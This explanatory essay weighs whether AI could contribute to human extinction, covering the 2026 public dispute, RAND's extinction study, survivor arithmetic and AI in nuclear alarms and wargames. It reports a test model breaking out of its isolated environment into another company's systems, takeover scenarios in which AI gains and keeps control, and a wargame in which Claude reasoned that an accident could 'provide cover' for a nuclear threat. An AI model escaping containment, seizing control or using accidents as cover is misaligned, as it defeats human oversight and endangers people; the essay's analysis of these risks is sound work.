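# Could AI contribute to human extinction, and is it fair to dismiss the worry as doom-mongering?

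## What is claimed, and who calls it doom-mongering

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence think it could contribute to human extinction, either because people use it to kill or because AI systems escape human control. Others in the field, and many writers outside it, regard the idea as fantasy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the case for worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the argument has had defenders and mockers ever since. It reached a mass audience in September 2026.

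On the 8th of that month Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of text. In a thread on X, which International Business Times covers in full in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people developing the technology sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), replied within hours that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10 per cent "within the next decade" and added, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic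 researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". According to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, he declined to give a number because he thinks the danger depends on choices that companies and governments have yet to make.

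Much of the coverage blurred what the two researchers had said. Coxon was describing what other people believe, with a date around 2030, while Hubinger was giving his own estimate for the period up to 2036. Both said that current models could not cause extinction, so the dispute is about future systems.

The replies were scornful. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of the AI industry, complained of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Richard Seymour wrote of an "extinction fantasy" in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Philip Ball, a science writer, argued in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth about its own genius. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits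 on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, called the arguments "sci-fi" in an Associated Press article that ran as the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). Seymour thinks the warnings are salesmanship, but Marcus thinks at least some of the companies mean what they say.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the notable signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement gives no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would happen. That probably made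 it easier for so many people to sign, and it also left readers to supply those details themselves.

### The terms

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, without a person approving each step. It therefore has many more chances to do something its makers did not foresee, as Eastern Eye points out in *Why are companies unable to do anything*. For example, in July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly isolated environment broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

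A misaligned AI is a system whose learned goals differ from those its developers or users meant it to have. Developers train a modern model rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and then try to find out what goals it has learned. The Associated Press article uses "misalignment" more loosely, for what a system does when it acts without authorization or evades oversight. Such conduct doesn't prove that a system has bad goals, since one with good goals can still malfunction. A system with bad goals may also behave well for as long as that serves them. Bostrom's paper-clip maximizer, a thought experiment from 2003, illustrates misaligned goals without any malice. Someone tells a very powerful AI to make as many paper clips as possible, and it follows the instruction literally, converting the Earth and then parts of space into paper-clip factories, which is not what the person meant.

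Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People often confuse it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI closer to human level in all areas. Coxon's phrase "self-improving superintelligence" refers to a suspected route from AGI to superintelligence, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that an AI need not exceed all human capabilities to become very dangerous and only has to surpass enough of them. An AI in a military system might make a fatal mistake without surpassing humans at anything.

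Extinction means the death of every human being. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says he means this literally, "like the last human drawing the last breath", in the CNN article that Scripps News republished as *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people would be worse than anything in recorded history, but it would not be extinction, because 83 million people would still be alive.

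Existential catastrophe includes extinction and also any permanent loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its own future. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that matter. It may lead to extinction, but people might also live with it for a long time or recover from it. Public statements do not always distinguish these outcomes. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. The shorthand p(doom), a person's stated probability of disaster from AI, is also ambiguous, and two people who both answer "10 per cent" may be forecasting different things. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse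 of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

### Four claims that travel together

"AI could kill us all" can express at least four claims. The first is that extinction from AI is possible, because some chain of events could lead to it and nothing we know rules it out. The second is that it is likely, and the third is that it is years away rather than generations. The fourth is that the risk should govern policy, so governments and companies should act on it now, even if that sets back their other goals.

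These claims are largely independent. An event can be possible but very improbable, or probable in the long run but still far off. Policy can also address unlikely events, just as people insure their houses even though most houses never burn down.

Signing the 2023 statement meant accepting that extinction from AI is possible and endorsing a policy, but not taking a view on how likely it is or when it might happen. Hubinger goes further by giving a period and a minimum probability, though a chance just above 10 per cent is compatible with thinking that humanity will probably be fine. Soares calls extinction "the most likely outcome". Coxon moved from possible to likely within a week. His post said that AI "could" kill everyone, and by the weekend he was telling the BBC that there was "a strong chance" of humanity's end in the near term unless development slowed soon, as The News International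 reported in *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

Critics differ just as much over which claim they reject. Marcus mainly disputes the timing. He presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually and denies that it will wipe out humanity by 2030, though he also says he has never seen anyone explain carefully how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill people to killing all of them. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and whom Ball quotes, objects on policy grounds that rules built around "a future fantasy" distract from governing the technology that already exists. Ball himself says the real counter-argument concerns the framing and has little to do with the numbers, so no estimate of the risk, high or low, would settle his disagreement with Hubinger.

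So "doom-mongering" can be a fair charge against one claim and an unfair charge against a related one. The word "dismissal" is best kept for the view that the risk of extinction from AI deserves no serious attention. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand and wants a few competent people to monitor it is not dismissing it.

### Three routes

Critics can also accept one route to extinction and reject another. A columnist in TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* grants that AI might end humanity through autonomous weapons or by making weapons of mass destruction easier to design, but insists that a language model could never decide to do so because it has no mind. He is right to treat these cases separately, even if one disputes his claim about minds.

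A route is a chain of events leading from the development or use of AI to extinction. The accidental route starts with a malfunction, error or miscalculation, and nobody intends what follows. For example, a system that helps to detect incoming missiles misreads harmless data, and a government launches its own missiles in response. On the incidental route, people die as a side effect of activity that is going as its operators, human or AI, intend. An economy run by machines might cover farmland with solar panels because they are more profitable than wheat. On the deliberate route, a person, institution, state or AI system chooses to kill people on a large scale. A sect might, for instance, use AI to design a plague and then release it.

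Andrew Critch, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, classify the scenarios differently in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They wrote the paper for everyone who hears the warning and asks "But how?". It covers "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans, and so leaves out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. Their decision tree first separates unintentional omnicides from intentional ones, then divides the intentional ones by who intended the killing: a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or the AI itself. A scenario that fits several branches goes into the earliest one. Critch and Tsimerman wrote a story for each branch.

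| Branch of the tree | The story Critch and Tsimerman tell | Route |
|---|---|---|
| No intent to kill | Robots become the main producers, consumers and voters; farmland goes to machine infrastructure and people starve | Incidental |
| Intent of a state | Drone fleets with fixed "red lines" answer each violation with a bigger one until the war is global | Accidental, unless a government wanted that war |
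| Intent of an institution | A robotics company at war with governments releases pathogens by drone and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip | Deliberate |
| Intent of individuals | Small groups rehearse a worldwide attack in simulated worlds until the plan works | Deliberate |
| Intent of an AI | AI systems seize the internet and many robots, win a war with human allies, and later harvest the biosphere, people included | Partly deliberate, partly incidental |

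The drone war shows why the two schemes can classify the same catastrophe differently. Critch and Tsimerman borrow a legal doctrine, transferred intent, under which a killer who means to shoot one person and hits ten has murdered ten. The drones' owners meant to kill some enemies, so they count the whole catastrophe as intentional. But nobody in the story wants a world war. Leaders tighten their automatic rules to look tough, the rules prove too aggressive, and backing down looks weak. Preventing such a war takes slower escalation and better-designed systems, much as with a false missile alarm. Catching would-be mass murderers would not help, so the drone war belongs with the accidents. The tree has no separate branch for accidents, and an accident in which nobody meant to kill anyone would share the first branch with the starving farmers.

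Borderline cases need a rule, especially when an AI does the killing. An AI that kills people to remove an obstacle, for instance because they might switch it off, is on the deliberate route. An AI that takes the land people need for food is on the incidental route, even if it could foresee that they would starve. One test is to imagine that the people somehow survive. Killing them was part of the plan if their survival would defeat it, and their deaths were a side effect if the plan would work just as well.

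By that rule, the last story in the table includes both kinds of killing. The deaths are incidental when the machines strip forests and fields for material, but deliberate when they process human bodies for fuel. The story of the starving farmers is also mixed, since the machines kill human rebels "as pests" before hunger causes most of the deaths. Soares himself describes the danger mainly as incidental harm. He says AIs that do not care about people would "just transform the world into a configuration that we cannot survive".

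These stories counter the complaint that nobody can name a mechanism, and they give critics definite steps to dispute. They are not evidence that those steps will happen, and Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities. The first four end with the deaths of "most" or "almost all" people or, at the most extreme, "most or all". Only the AI takeover story clearly continues until the survivors die too. It also shows that loss of control can be far from extinction, because the survivors first live pleasant, entertaining lives under machines they can no longer overrule.

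Public discussion focuses mostly on one version of the deliberate route, biological attack. Coxon gave bioweapons as his example of misuse that could kill everyone in an interview for CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough"*. Bengio told a New York Times columnist in 2024 that he was losing sleep over an AI-made "super-coronavirus", a remark that Fox News repeated in *Apocalypse Now?*. Biological attack probably gets this attention because everyone remembers Covid-19, a pathogen spreads by itself once released, and the scenario requires only a malicious person with a capable AI assistant. There are also real cases to report. In the week Coxon resigned, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists from using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. But the arguments over bioweapons do not apply to the other routes. Eric Xing, a machine-learning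 professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a second doctorate in microbiology, objects that making a pathogen is delicate work and that law enforcement already controls the supply chains for such weapons. Even if he is entirely right, those obstacles would not prevent a false missile alarm, or keep farmland in use once machines had a more profitable purpose for it.

The first question is what it would take to kill everyone, because extinction requires much more than disaster does. Next are the ways it could happen: by accident, as a side effect of something else, or deliberately, with killing by humans considered before killing by AI. Any probability estimate has to be based on these, so it comes after them. The remaining questions are whose judgement deserves weight, which reasons for dismissal hold up, and how small a risk has to be before people may reasonably set it aside.

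## Checking what it would take to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, examines whether AI could kill every human being. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon wrote it at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank best known for its cold-war work on nuclear strategy. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. One good counterexample would refute it. In a summary for Scientific American, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lead author Michael Vermeer writes that the team began as sceptics and saw little use in the percentages that forecasters attach to AI doom.

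The researchers asked whether an AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try. That seems a sensible place to start, because we can count warheads and islands but can't inspect the motives of a machine that doesn't exist yet. They counted only literal extinction. They then worked out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, which people already fear as threats to the species.

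### Warheads, germs and gases

If an AI somehow fired all of the roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads that nine countries own, humanity would probably survive, according to Vermeer. People live in too many places for the explosions to hit them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs.

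The ash matters because most of the deaths in a large nuclear war might come from hunger. *Public health and nuclear winter* describes the mechanism, known as nuclear winter. Burning cities send smoke into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out. It stays there for years, spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight, so the surface cools and crops fail.

Scientists disagree about how bad this would be. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of the field, contrasts two modelling teams. Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, while Reisner and colleagues predicted less soot and milder effects. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did not settle the disagreement. It found that uncertainty builds up at each step from explosion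 to famine, and is greatest about the fires themselves and how people would respond.

This dispute concerns billions of lives, but it has much less bearing on extinction. Five billion deaths would be about 61 per cent of humanity, leaving more than 3 billion people alive. Some of them would be in places where the cold was less severe. Climate models suggest that Southern Hemisphere islands, such as New Zealand and Australia, might be less affected than the northern continents, according to *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands*. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. However, the National Academies committee did not assess radioactive fallout, because Congress had asked only about "non-fallout" effects, as Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. The committee's work therefore provides no independent support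 for RAND's claim that fallout would leave some farmland usable.

The most common mistake in this debate is treating "5 billion dead" as "extinction." Worried people make it when they present a terrible war as a complete route to extinction, and most of Critch and Tsimerman's stories also don't explain how everyone would die.

Pathogens worried the RAND team more. Natural plagues have never come close to ending the species, but Vermeer writes that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably reach nearly 100 per cent lethality, and that an AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, so the AI would have to infect them anyway or kill them another way. In the full report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the researchers say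 they could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".

Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone even if an AI sped it up, because people could move, as far as the poles if they had to. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team calculated that releasing a smaller mass of them than the world makes of plastic each year would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Anyone producing that much would have to evade international monitoring. The researchers called this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said it was unclear what an AI would contribute.

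The study was meant to show that AI could not conclusively threaten extinction. It ruled out one weapon, left the second open and found that the third would work if anyone could deploy it. Killing everyone "wouldn't be that easy", according to the subtitle of Vermeer's article. That is a fair summary as long as it isn't taken to mean that killing everyone is impossible. Vermeer says it is not absurd to think that AI will one day kill us all.

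### Counting the survivors

Vermeer starts with an imaginary pathogen that kills 99.99 per cent of people. About 8.2 billion people were alive when he wrote, so about 820,000 would survive. If a cause kills a share *m* of a population *N*, *N* × (1 − *m*) people are left. Each further nine in the percentage divides the number of survivors by ten.

| Share of humanity killed | People left out of 8.2 billion |
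|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 82 million |
| 99.99 per cent | 820,000 |
| 99.9999 per cent | 8,200 |
| 99.99995 per cent | about 4,000 |
| 99.999999 per cent | 82 |

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the human population. A catastrophe would have to kill about 99.99995 per cent of humanity, or all but one person in two million, to leave fewer than 4,000 survivors.

Lethality alone can't kill everyone. The share of humanity that a cause kills equals the share it reaches multiplied by the death rate among those people. A disease that killed everyone who caught it but missed one person in a thousand would leave 8.2 million people alive. Beyond a certain point, making the disease deadlier wouldn't raise the death toll, and humanity's survival would depend on the people it never reached, such as islanders, crews at sea, remote villagers and anyone who isolated themselves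 in time.

Isolated groups also matter because their survivors would already be living together. Suppose instead that the 820,000 survivors were scattered at random, one in every 10,000 people, perhaps because they happened to be immune. A city of a million would have 100 people left, a town of 20,000 would have two, and most villages would have none. These survivors would have to find one another before they could farm or raise children together. A remote island that the disease never reached would still have its families, its fishing boats, and people who knew how to use them. A few thousand islanders might well have better prospects than a much larger number of people living alone.

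### How few people could start again

A catastrophe could cause human extinction without killing everyone at once if it left the survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, as ÓhÉigeartaigh puts it. Conservation biologists call this threshold in animals the minimum viable population, the size above which a population can persist for a stated time with a stated probability. The threshold therefore depends on the time and probability chosen.

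Many of the larger figures come from genetics. Under the 50/500 rule, a species needs an effective population of at least 50 in the short term and 500 in the long term. Effective population is roughly the number of randomly mating breeders that would lose genetic variety at the observed rate, and it is usually much smaller than the actual population. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites a ratio of about one to ten, so an effective population of 500 means roughly 5,000 animals. It also cites an analysis of 102 vertebrate populations by Reed and colleagues, in which the median minimum viable population was 5,816 adults. Vermeer's "few thousand" is of the same order of magnitude.

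A population below such a threshold can still survive, however. In a standard model, a population with a constant effective size *N*ₑ has an inbreeding coefficient of 1 − (1 − 1/(2*N*ₑ))ᵗ after *t* generations. If 4,000 people have an effective size of 400 and their number stays constant for 40 generations, or about a thousand years, the coefficient reaches 0.0488. At that level, the model in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) gives survival 7.1 to 11.5 per cent lower than without inbreeding, which is a serious burden but one the population could probably survive. The burden would build up more slowly if the population grew.

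People who plan voyages to other stars have asked the same question about humans, and their answers differ widely. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel*, found by simulation that 98 people could be enough. They compare this with earlier estimates of 150 to 180 by Moore and 14,000 to 44,000 by Smith. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about who has children with whom, and when. Marin and Beluffi's crew choose partners to avoid inbreeding, which would be hard for refugees to do. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, objects that such work leaves out engineering and labour. A group with enough genetic variety can still die if nobody can repair essential equipment.

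Better evidence comes from Brazil, where real societies have crashed and recovered. In *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014) studied censuses of indigenous peoples who had lost most of their members around the time of contact with outsiders. Among 128 groups, the median low point was 108 people. A few groups apparently recovered from fewer than ten people, and most surviving groups were growing again within a decade, often by 3 to 4 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, 108 people would become a million in a little over three centuries. In simulations of the century after contact, a group of two died out in 98 per cent of runs, but groups of more than 500 almost never did.

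These results probably overstate small groups' chances of survival. The simulation ignored inbreeding, and some of the growth in the censuses came from immigration or from groups merging. More importantly, the data could include only groups that survived, and about 75 per cent of the known societies in Brazil had died out after the Europeans came.

Recovery also depends heavily on whether the cause of the crash is still at work. *Inevitable fates?* (Smith, Ewen and colleagues, 2026) looked at 141 bird and mammal species whose wild populations had been below 50 at some point since 1950. Of the 51 species that conservationists helped directly, for instance by controlling predators or moving animals, 31 recovered to at least 100. Only two of the other 90 did. The comparison is observational, since conservationists did not choose species at random, and people can do for themselves much of what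 conservationists do for animals. But a few hundred people on fertile land with no enemy would be in a much better position than a few hundred whom something is still hunting.

Prehistory doesn't settle how hard humans are to wipe out, because the evidence that our ancestors survived a severe population crash is disputed. Some geneticists have inferred that human ancestors dwindled to about 1,280 breeding individuals more than 800,000 years ago and stayed near that level for over 100,000 years, which would be remarkable evidence of resilience. Cousins and Durvasula, in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that a model without the crash fits the genetic data better.

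The exact minimum number of survivors needed to avoid extinction is uncertain. A few hundred people living together with food and tools would have a real chance, and several thousand would have a good one. The uncertainty makes little difference here, because lowering the threshold from 4,000 people to 100 only raises the share that a cause must kill from 99.99995 to 99.999999 per cent. Both figures are far above even the grimmest estimate for nuclear winter.

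### What the AI would need

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to finish the job, and that its attempt would fail if any of them were missing:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
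- the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it

An AI runs on computers that need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and for now people supply all of them. In the pandemic scenario, these people would fall ill like everyone else. The researchers expected that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down", as The Sociable quotes them, and that the isolated communities would then be safe from it. An AI that killed the people maintaining it too early would therefore stop running before it had killed everyone.

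No present system has all four, but Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build one that does, perhaps without meaning to. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report similarly concludes that today's systems cannot bring about a loss of control, and that they would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown before they could. Loss of control is easier to bring about than extinction, though, because it does not require a wish to kill anyone and could happen while people still kept the power stations running.

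Vermeer also writes that none of the team's scenarios "could happen by accident". The reasoning is clearest for the gases. Making enough of them would take a vast, long-running factory programme, which somebody would notice unless the maker deliberately concealed it. The argument is persuasive for these three weapons, used alone in today's world, but it does not show that AI accidents can't contribute to extinction. An accident could cause a disaster from which the species later failed to recover, and the report allows for something like this when it warns that a surviving population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". The argument also depends on there still being people who would object to the factories and could shut them down.

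### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on such dangers, published a reply the following month, arguing that RAND had studied the wrong sequence of events. Conquerors seldom begin by killing the whole population, it said. They show enough strength to make resistance look pointless, and the population gives in. Its example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million and was followed by the Netherlands' surrender. An AI might need even less violence if it could manipulate public opinion or pay people to do what it wanted. Once in control, it could kill everyone by any means and at any pace. The Observatory also objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI should restrict itself to three weapons that people already know about.

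This fixes a weakness in the study. Much of the difficulty in RAND's scenarios comes from haste and secrecy, because the AI has to strike before people understand what is happening and then reach the survivors while its own power supply is failing. An AI in secure control could first build robots to run the power stations. It would no longer need to hide its factories, and it could search for isolated communities one at a time. It also seems less necessary for the AI to have extinction as its objective. If nobody can shut the factories down, an AI that merely doesn't care about people might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of pursuing other goals.

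But the reply assumes the hardest step, that an AI could gain control and keep it. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, through commanders whose orders their soldiers obeyed. Nobody can surrender on behalf of 8 billion people in nearly 200 states, some of them with nuclear weapons. German rule in the Netherlands also ended after five years, because outside powers were able to end it. And control wouldn't by itself give an AI a reason to kill everyone. Rulers usually need the people they rule, and an AI would need them too until it could maintain itself. RAND's fourth requirement therefore still applies, though if the reply is right, an AI would have no deadline for meeting it.

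Brazil is a more instructive precedent than Rotterdam. Under the colonizers and their successors, the indigenous peoples suffered epidemics, slavery and violence. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the country lost more than 95 per cent of its indigenous population to colonization. No single weapon did this, and much of it happened without a plan to exterminate anyone, which supports the Observatory's view that domination can be deadly by many means. Yet after the colonizers and their successors had dominated for five centuries, 238 contacted societies still existed when Hamilton and colleagues wrote, and the government listed 23 confirmed locations of groups that had no contact with the outside world. A machine trying to kill them all might search harder than people who mostly wanted land and labour, but without that goal it would have to destroy the forest they live in to wipe them out.

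### Several causes at once

Sceptics can err too, by concluding that humanity is safe because each possible weapon, taken alone, would leave survivors. Vermeer and his colleagues noted that "a capable adversarial actor might choose to employ multiple methods together", as The Sociable quotes them, and that a pathogen would not have to be more than 99 per cent lethal if nuclear weapons then hit the places where survivors had gathered.

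A cause that kills 99.9 per cent of humanity leaves 8.2 million people, which is nowhere near extinction. But if a second, equally deadly cause strikes those survivors, 8,200 are left, and a third leaves eight. This multiplication is valid only if surviving one cause makes a person neither more nor less likely to survive the next. People who live through a plague because they are on a remote island are probably also far from the nearest nuclear target, so a nuclear war would kill a smaller share of them. Other survivors would be hungry or injured, with no hospitals or fuel, and might die from a shock they would once have survived. An attacker who chose the second cause to target survivors of the first would kill even more of them. Nobody knows which effect would dominate. After reviewing the research on combined threats, ÓhÉigeartaigh still calls extinction "a very high bar" for several of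 them together.

He also thinks that technologies nobody has developed yet plausibly pose the greatest direct risk of extinction. RAND's findings are therefore only so reassuring, because they cover means of killing that people understood in 2025. But that doesn't justify assuming that an AI would invent something sufficient. Any invention would still have to reach the people on the islands and in the forests, and the AI would have to keep working after the last engineer died.

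## Checking the accidental route

On the accidental route, something goes wrong and the damage spreads before people can stop it, without anyone trying to hunt down the last survivors. Machines fail every day and the damage rarely spreads far, so anyone who thinks an AI accident could contribute to human extinction has to explain how a single fault could grow into a global disaster.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out what an explanation of accidental extinction must contain. A fault or misjudgement causes one system to fail, and the failure spreads because other systems depend on it. People try to stop the spread but can't, and the survivors fail to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. A well-documented software failure, for instance, is not evidence about whether the people it hurt would ever recover.

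An AI system that helps a government detect missiles could cause a catastrophe only if several safeguards failed. Its developers must have left a flaw in it, and the testers must have missed the flaw or had no say. The government must have given the system's output enough influence to matter, and officials who could have forbidden this must have allowed it. The operators must then fail to catch the error in time. Sienicki and Sienicki call these failures of alignment, evaluation, containment, governance and intervention, and they add a final failure of recovery. One barrier that holds can be enough to stop the accident. They give no probabilities, so their analysis can help readers decide what to ask, but not how worried to be.

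A long list of barriers can be falsely reassuring. If six barriers each failed one time in ten, independently, all six would fail together once in a million. But if one shared weakness, such as a power cut or an assumption that everybody made, disabled all six one time in a hundred, they would fail together about ten thousand times as often. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming independence because safeguards that look separate often rely on the same communications, institutions and information.

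### The alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites signalled a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in the bunker that received the data, had to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way. A missile would take roughly half an hour to arrive, which left Soviet leaders only minutes to decide whether to fire back. Petrov reported a malfunction, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

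The system's designers had not foreseen that pattern of light. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss this general problem as distributional change, in which a system that does well in tests can fail when conditions in use are different, even if the data look familiar. A warning system that learned from examples would be especially prone to this failure, since nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on.

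Petrov used information that the satellites didn't provide. He thought a real American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radars had not confirmed a launch. He later said he was only about half sure that the alarm was false.

Petrov's role is easily exaggerated. His report was advice, and his superiors would have had to believe in an attack and order a reply before anyone launched anything. People still disagree about how close that night came to war. Humans also don't always calm things down. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet pilot following orders from the ground had shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard.

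A person is a good check on a machine only if he has independent information, time to think and the authority to disagree. AI could take these away even if a person kept the job. If software merged the satellite and radar data into a single figure, say a 97 per cent chance of attack, an officer in Petrov's position would have nothing to compare it with. But AI might also have recognized that the satellite had detected sunlight rather than missiles.

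### Ten false alarms a year

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the human check. Suppose the world's warning systems produce ten serious false alarms a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past human review and causing a launch. The chance of at least one such launch in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 per cent. If haste or automation raises the chance per alarm to 1 in 100, the yearly chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent.

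| Serious false alarms a year | Chance that each passes review | Chance of a launch within a year | Within thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 9.6 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 per cent | 26 per cent |

In the last row, AI removes nine out of ten false alarms but makes reviewers ten times as likely to believe the one that remains, so the risk is unchanged. To tell whether a new system lowers the risk, one has to know both how many mistakes it makes and how likely people are to believe them.

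The historical record is a rough check on the first two rows. The nuclear powers have run missile-warning systems for about 65 years without an accidental launch. The chance of such a record is about 52 per cent if the risk is 1 per cent a year, and about 1 in 700 if it is 9.6 per cent a year. The higher figure therefore describes the past poorly, though it could still describe a future in which governments had changed the review. We would also expect this record if the true risk had been far below 1 per cent a year. Worried readers therefore can't treat every near miss as proof that luck is running out, and sceptics are also wrong to count each one as proof that the safeguards work.

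The example also assumes that every alarm has the same chance of passing review, but that chance can depend on when the alarm comes. Petrov doubted the report of five missiles partly because such a small surprise attack made no sense. In the middle of a war, it might have. Suppose that nine of the ten alarms come in quiet times and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing review, while the tenth comes during a crisis and has a 1 in 100 chance. The yearly risk is still about 1 per cent, but more than nine-tenths of it comes from the crisis alarm. A good record of catching false alarms in quiet times may therefore be weak evidence that review would work in a crisis.

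### Language models in a simulated crisis

No nuclear power is known to have given a language model authority to launch, but researchers have had models play national leaders in simulations. Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models this way in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study is now mostly of historical interest because its models are long out of date.

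*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement, without knowing the other's choice. The thirty options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

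Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Counting each side of every game separately, 32 out of 42 used them, or about three in four. Opponents responded to nuclear threats and attacks by de-escalating only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

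A different figure, 95 per cent, has spread more widely. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that advanced models resorted to "nuclear blackmail or escalation" in 95 per cent of crises. In Payne's results, that is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations, not the share in which they used nuclear weapons.

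To imitate the confusion of war, Payne added a rule that, with a small probability, replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only that model was told the change was an accident. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice by accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule escalated both to all-out war. Gemini chose the third war. An accident of the same kind during a diplomatic protest would have done much less harm.

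The models also did not always try to limit the damage from their accidents. Claude noted in its private reasoning that one of its own accidents might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear threat. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 to prevent that sort of misunderstanding.

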